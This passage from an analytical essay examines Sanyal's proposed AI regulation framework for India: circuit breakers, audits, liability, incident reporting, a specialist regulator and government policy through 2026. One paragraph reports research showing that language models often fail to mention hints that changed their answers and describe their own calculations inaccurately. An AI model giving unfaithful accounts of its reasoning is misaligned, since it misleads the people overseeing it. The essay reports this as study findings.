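Circuit breakers have not always worked as planned. On 5 October 2012, abnormal orders from one member of the National Stock Exchange sent its Nifty index down by 10%. The breaker tripped, but the exchange's computers kept executing orders already in the system. Within seconds the fall had reached 15.54%, according to a Finance Ministry statement reprinted by TaxTMI. Officials reopened the market after about ten minutes because other markets were functioning normally, although the rules required a halt of at least 30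 minutes. SEBI later tightened the system, and its *Index based market-wide circuit breaker mechanism* (2015) requires exchanges to recalculate the index after every trade and cancel all unmatched orders when the breaker trips. This is a good example of the feedback that Sanyal recommends, although the flaw was discovered only after a real failure.

The breaker tripped twice more in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 13 March trading stopped for 45 minutes after a 10% fall, and the market then recovered and closed higher, according to Outlook Business' *In A Historic Volatile Session Circuit Breakers Applied In 12 Years* (2020). On 23 March trading stopped for another 45 minutes, but prices kept falling afterwards, according to The Tribune's *Covid triggers worst market crash in Dalal Street's history*. The Sensex, India's other main index, fell a record 13.15% that day. Neither day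 is strong evidence for or against the halts, because nobody knows what prices would have done without them.

China's experience was much worse. At the start of 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On 4 January the market hit the first limit at 1:12 pm and closed for the day at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016). On 7 January the market closed half an hour after opening. That night the regulator suspended the breaker, explaining that "the negative effect is bigger than the positive one", as quoted in The Himalayan Times' *CSRC calls off circuit breakers* (2016).

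One likely reason is the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before they are locked in, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, prices became much more volatile as they neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Data from real markets supported the model. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders had a strong reason to sell before the second.

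The evidence is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015) notes that earlier studies found a magnet effect in Taiwan and South Korea but not in treasury bond futures. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down as individual Chinese shares approached their daily limits. These limits apply to one share at a time, so they may work differently from a market-wide halt.

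A similar rush could happen with AI. If companies know that a regulator will shut down a service once errors reach a certain level, they may hurry their most important jobs through as errors approach that level, and overload a system that is already failing. A regulator could reduce this risk by spacing its thresholds widely and testing them in simulations first.

An AI regulator would also lack some of a stock exchange's advantages. An exchange can measure trouble with one number, the index, and can stop all trading on its own computers. AI systems run on many companies' machines, and no index measures how badly they are behaving. A market can also close for 45 minutes without much physical harm, but an AI system that balances a power grid cannot safely stop unless an older control system, or enough trained staff, can take over at once. Sanyal and his co-authors do not mention such a backup,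 and without one an override could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

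## Audits, liability and a specialist regulator

An operator who doesn't know what an AI system is doing can't tell when to stop it. Sanyal intends the other three parts of his framework to supply that knowledge and to give companies a reason to act on it. He takes them mostly from company law and securities regulation.

### Opening systems to inspection

Sanyal and colleagues propose four transparency measures. Regulators would promote open-source licences for core algorithms so that outside experts could examine them. Developers would have to produce a standardised factsheet covering revision logs, data sources, training procedures, test results and known limitations. Auditors would periodically check how companies build and run their systems and how well they can explain them. Companies would also have to disclose "extreme outcomes", a term Sanyal and his co-authors do not define.

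The factsheets are the most useful of these, and many developers already publish something similar. A factsheet that gave a face-recognition program's error rates by sex and skin colour would have revealed the problem that MIT researchers had to discover themselves.

Open licensing would achieve less. The source code of ordinary software contains the rules that the program follows, but a neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply numbers, and its behaviour depends on its weights. An expert who read only the code of a language model would not learn whether it gives dangerous medical advice. If the developer published the weights too, experts could test the model, but anyone could also copy it. Nobody could halt or recall the copies, which would weaken the manual overrides that Sanyal wants. Auditors don't need an open licence, because they could examine a company's models in confidence,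 as financial auditors examine its books.

Sanyal and his co-authors would base these audits on cybersecurity checks, partly to reinforce the idea that AI systems are "carefully designed and managed digital constructs", although they earlier describe AI as self-organising and unpredictable. A security check can establish whether an outsider could steal or tamper with a model, but it provides very little evidence of how the model treats loan applicants, so auditors would have to test that separately.

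AI auditors would also have to work faster than financial auditors. A company's accounts for last year don't change during an audit, but a developer may replace a model several times a year. Auditing each major update makes more sense than auditing on a fixed date.

At the February 2026 summit, Sanyal proposed compulsory audits only for AI systems above certain thresholds, according to Digital Watch's summary. This would spare small developers a large expense. But a threshold is a rough estimate of risk, based on the assumption that systems above it are more likely to do serious harm. If the threshold is a number of users or an amount of computing power, officials can at least measure it without much argument.

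### What an explanation is worth

At the "DATE with Tech" event in November 2023, Sanyal argued that AI developers should have to explain what their AI is doing, just as companies have to explain their business models and accounts. Outlook Business quoted him as saying "you need standards of explainability".

Matthan replied in his column for Mint that transparency often reduces an AI system's performance. He did not see why he should give up a radiology system that was much better than a doctor at spotting a potentially fatal disease on a scan just because nobody could explain its algorithm. He accepted worse performance where "human life and liberty are at stake", though a scan for a fatal disease seems to be such a case.

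A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, provides good evidence for his main point. Breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced the reading work by 44%. The researchers could measure this benefit without explaining any individual result. Radiologists still made the final decisions, so the trial does not show that AI alone is better than they are.

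Good average results can also hide a flaw. In 2018 researchers in New York studied a program that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. It did worse at hospitals whose X-rays were not in its training data. This was probably in part because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients. A reliable explanation of the program's results might have exposed this shortcut early, but a test at another hospital also exposed it.

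Language models often give unreliable explanations of their own answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, added hints to test questions and checked whether models mentioned using them when writing out their reasoning. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Another team at Anthropic traced the calculations inside a smaller model as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Tracing gives better evidence than the model's own account, but the team could follow only part of the calculation, and even short prompts took hours of work.

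A regulator that required an explanation of every output would get a lot of plausible text that may have little to do with the real causes. It would do better to require test results, error rates for different groups and records of failures, none of which makes a model less accurate. Matthan's objection is therefore much weaker against audits than against compulsory explanations. Lending is a partial exception, because people who are refused a loan need a true reason, and simpler models that can provide one are often nearly as accurate as complex ones.

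### Who pays when a system fails

Sanyal wants the law to assign responsibility before a failure and impose penalties after it. He and his colleagues would divide duties among developers, operators and users, and build in ways to trace a failure to whoever was responsible. They warn that the makers of AI tools "will not be let off easily for supposed unintended consequences".

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses. The developer might have a duty to test it and state which patients it is unsuitable for, the hospital to respect those limits, and the doctor to check unusual doses. After an overdose, a court would ask who had failed in their duty. Knowing this in advance, all three would have a reason to be careful.

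Sanyal takes the company board as his model. Directors approve the accounts and may be personally liable if they are false, so they have a strong reason to ask questions. This safeguard failed at Satyam, a large Indian software company, whose chairman confessed in January 2009 that about a billion dollars of its cash did not exist. Its board included well-known independent directors, and Indian affiliates of Price Waterhouse had audited its accounts for years. A court sentenced the chairman to seven years in prison in 2015. It took SEBI until 2018 to bar the auditors from working for listed companies for two years, and a tribunal overturned the ban in 2019. AI auditors would have the same conflict of interest as company auditors if the developers they inspected chose and paid them. A regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning the auditors itself.

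A company's assets also limit how much skin in the game it can have. A start-up with $1 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a penalty above $1 million gives it little extra reason to be careful. Financial regulators deal with this partly by making traders pay margins in advance, but Sanyal and his co-authors propose no equivalent for AI. Compulsory insurance would be the closest equivalent, although insurers would have to estimate each system's risk to set a price.

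Matthan objected that it "may already be impossible" to pin responsibility for an outcome on one person or company, because developers give other software access to their models through application programming interfaces (APIs), and services such as Zapier let people who can't code connect several products.

A shopkeeper might connect her email to a language model and the model to a payment service. Suppose the model misreads a complaint and sends a customer's refund to a stranger. It could be very hard to say which product caused the error, because the email software, the model and the payment service may each have worked roughly as their makers promised. The law could still make the shopkeeper compensate the customer, then let her recover the money from any supplier whose product was faulty. Similarly, under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December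 2026, if several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves.

Assigning duties in advance therefore answers much of Matthan's objection, but it can be unfair. A shopkeeper cannot inspect a language model, and the company that made it may be abroad and have limited its liability by contract.

Sanyal's own theory implies a harder problem for liability. If harm emerges from the interaction of many systems, as when trading programs set off each other's selling, every developer and operator may have done their duty. Companies also cannot take specific precautions against harm that nobody can foresee, however large the penalty. Liability should therefore work better for ordinary failures, such as a badly tested medical program, than for the cascades that Sanyal fears most.

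### Reporting failures

Sanyal and his co-authors also want companies to report failures in a standard form, and investigators to find out what went wrong. This is one of the best ideas in the paper, because a regulator that doesn't use forecasts has to learn from events. But it conflicts with strict liability, since a company that has to pay for every failure has a reason to hide any that nobody has noticed.

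Aviation regulators have reduced this conflict. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA usually avoid a penalty. The Reserve Bank of India is considering something similar for banks that use AI. According to Digital Watch, Murlidhar Manchala, a Reserve Bank official, said at the summit that the Bank's framework allows some relief from supervisory action for firms that have good controls, report incidents openly and investigate the causes. Sanyal could adopt a similar rule, under which a company would still compensate victims but a prompt report would reduce or remove its fine.

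### A SEBI for AI

Sanyal and his co-authors describe their regulator as a "dynamic task force" that would consult industry and academics as it revised its rules. It would monitor AI systems live and keep two registers. One would list algorithms, to check compliance and to help Indian developers reuse them. The other would record unexpected events in the operation of AI models, so that the regulator could learn from them.

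At "DATE with Tech", Sanyal said the specialist regulator should understand the technology and watch how it evolves "instead of wasting time predicting where it will go". Matthan, who disagreed with most of the other proposals, supported this one. He wanted the regulator to have the power to issue directions and change rules quickly, provided it followed principles in line with India's democratic values.

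SEBI's history suggests that a specialist regulator needs legal powers as well as expertise. The government set it up in 1988, but Parliament gave it statutory powers only in 1992, the year a huge fraud by the stockbroker Harshad Mehta came to light. SEBI can now demand records, impose fines and ban people from the market. Brokers also need its permission to operate, which gives it influence over them before anything goes wrong. Sanyal and his co-authors mention licensing among the strengths of financial regulation but propose only a register for AI. Officials could use a register to see who is running a system, but they could not keep a careless company out unless the law also allowed them to refuse or cancel a registration.

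Data would be an even bigger problem. Every trade on an exchange leaves a record of the price, quantity and time, and SEBI can compare millions of these records with software. AI systems have no common record of this kind. A regulator that wanted to monitor chatbots live might have to read people's private conversations, and Sanyal and his co-authors list mass surveillance among the dangers of AI. It would be safer for companies to monitor their own systems and send the regulator only alerts and statistics, with auditors checking that they do so honestly.

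The regulator would also have to hire engineers who could earn much more at the companies they inspect. SEBI has had more than thirty years to train its staff. A new body could borrow experts from universities at first, but it would need a budget large enough to keep some of them.

Sanyal and his co-authors criticise China's algorithm register as "closed-door bureaucratic control" but do not say who could read the one they propose for India. Chinese companies must describe how they train their algorithms and submit a security self-assessment, and the authorities publish a list of registered algorithms with few details. An Indian register would be clearly better only if outsiders could read much more of it. Publishing the factsheets while keeping the weights and security flaws confidential would be a sensible compromise.

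By June 2026 Sanyal wanted an international body as well. In a speech at India Global Innovation Connect, a conference in New Delhi, he called for "clear accountability, identifiable actors who bear the consequences of failure", according to ANI's *India's AI Strategy* (2026). He added that the world would eventually need a system for governing AI "not unlike what SWIFT or the IMF represent for finance". SWIFT runs a messaging network through which banks arrange payments, and the IMF lends to governments in difficulty and monitors their economies, so neither is much like SEBI. The Basel Committee, whose members agree on bank standards that national regulators then enforce, would be a closer model for what he seems to want.

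### What India has done

India has so far relied on its existing regulators. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), said in January 2026 that India would regulate "only when necessary", according to FPF's *Taking stock*. Bodies such as SEBI and the Reserve Bank would oversee AI in their own fields.

The main statement of this policy is MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published on 5 November 2025. The ministry had received more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), and appointed a committee to write the final version. Some of the committee's recommendations resemble Sanyal's, but they are mostly softer:

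| Sanyal's proposal | November 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Liability divided in advance among developers, operators and users | Graded liability, depending on a party's function, the level of risk and whether it took due care |
| Compulsory incident reports and a register of unexpected events | A national database of AI incidents |
| Compulsory audits and factsheets | Mainly voluntary measures, including transparency reports |
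| A specialist regulator | Existing regulators, with a coordinating group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute |

The largest difference is over risk. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that the guidelines were risk-based and that India did not need a single AI law at that stage.

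There are good reasons to use existing regulators. The Reserve Bank knows far more about lending than a new AI agency would, and even in finance SEBI does not regulate everything. The telecom regulator has also begun to act on its own, and *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that it published draft guidelines on AI in telecommunications on 30 October 2026. But if banks and phone companies use the same model, a flaw in it could disrupt both, and neither regulator would see the whole problem. Such correlated failure is probably the best argument for Sanyal's regulator, or at least for a single incident register covering every sector.

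During 2026 the government moved towards a law. In February it issued binding rules that require online platforms to label AI-generated content and remove prohibited material within three hours. In April it created the AI Governance and Economic Group, a body of ministers and senior officials. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that officials expected the group to push for a legal framework covering all AI companies that operate in India. *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that by July Krishnan was talking about "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", though he warned that a law would take time.

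On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He said industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks now warranted a law. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). India therefore has neither a general AI law nor an AI regulator, although in November 2023 Sanyal had expected regulation to arrive "reasonably fast".

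### Influence and reception

It is difficult to show that Sanyal influenced any of this. The strongest link is that he and his co-authors had thanked Balaraman Ravindran and Matthan in their paper. Ravindran chaired the committee that wrote the 2025 guidelines, and Matthan was a member, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). But Matthan had publicly rejected much of the framework, so his presence is hardly evidence that the committee adopted it.

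A better-documented source for the guidelines is the Reserve Bank committee that reported on AI in finance in August 2025. The guidelines committee took its seven guiding principles from that committee, and Ravindran and Matthan served on both. Ideas such as human oversight and incident reporting were also common worldwide by then, and the EU's AI Act contains both.

Sanyal's council, the EAC-PM, does not seem to have a formal role in what comes next. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* names the government's chief economic adviser and principal scientific adviser as members of the new AI Governance and Economic Group, but mentions no one from the council.

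Matthan's column is the most substantial response from an Indian lawyer. He called treating AI as a complex adaptive system "refreshingly novel" and thought it could lead to a workable long-term solution, but only if the government adapted the principles to the way developers build AI. He later changed his emphasis, or at least accepted a compromise. In *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (Matthan, 2025), he welcomed guidelines that did not include the new regulator he had supported.

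The framework has had little apparent uptake abroad. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Complex Adaptive System Framework for AI Regulation* (2024) records the paper's release on 30 January 2024 and lists its status as "under deliberation", although the entry's title could suggest that India's government had adopted the framework.
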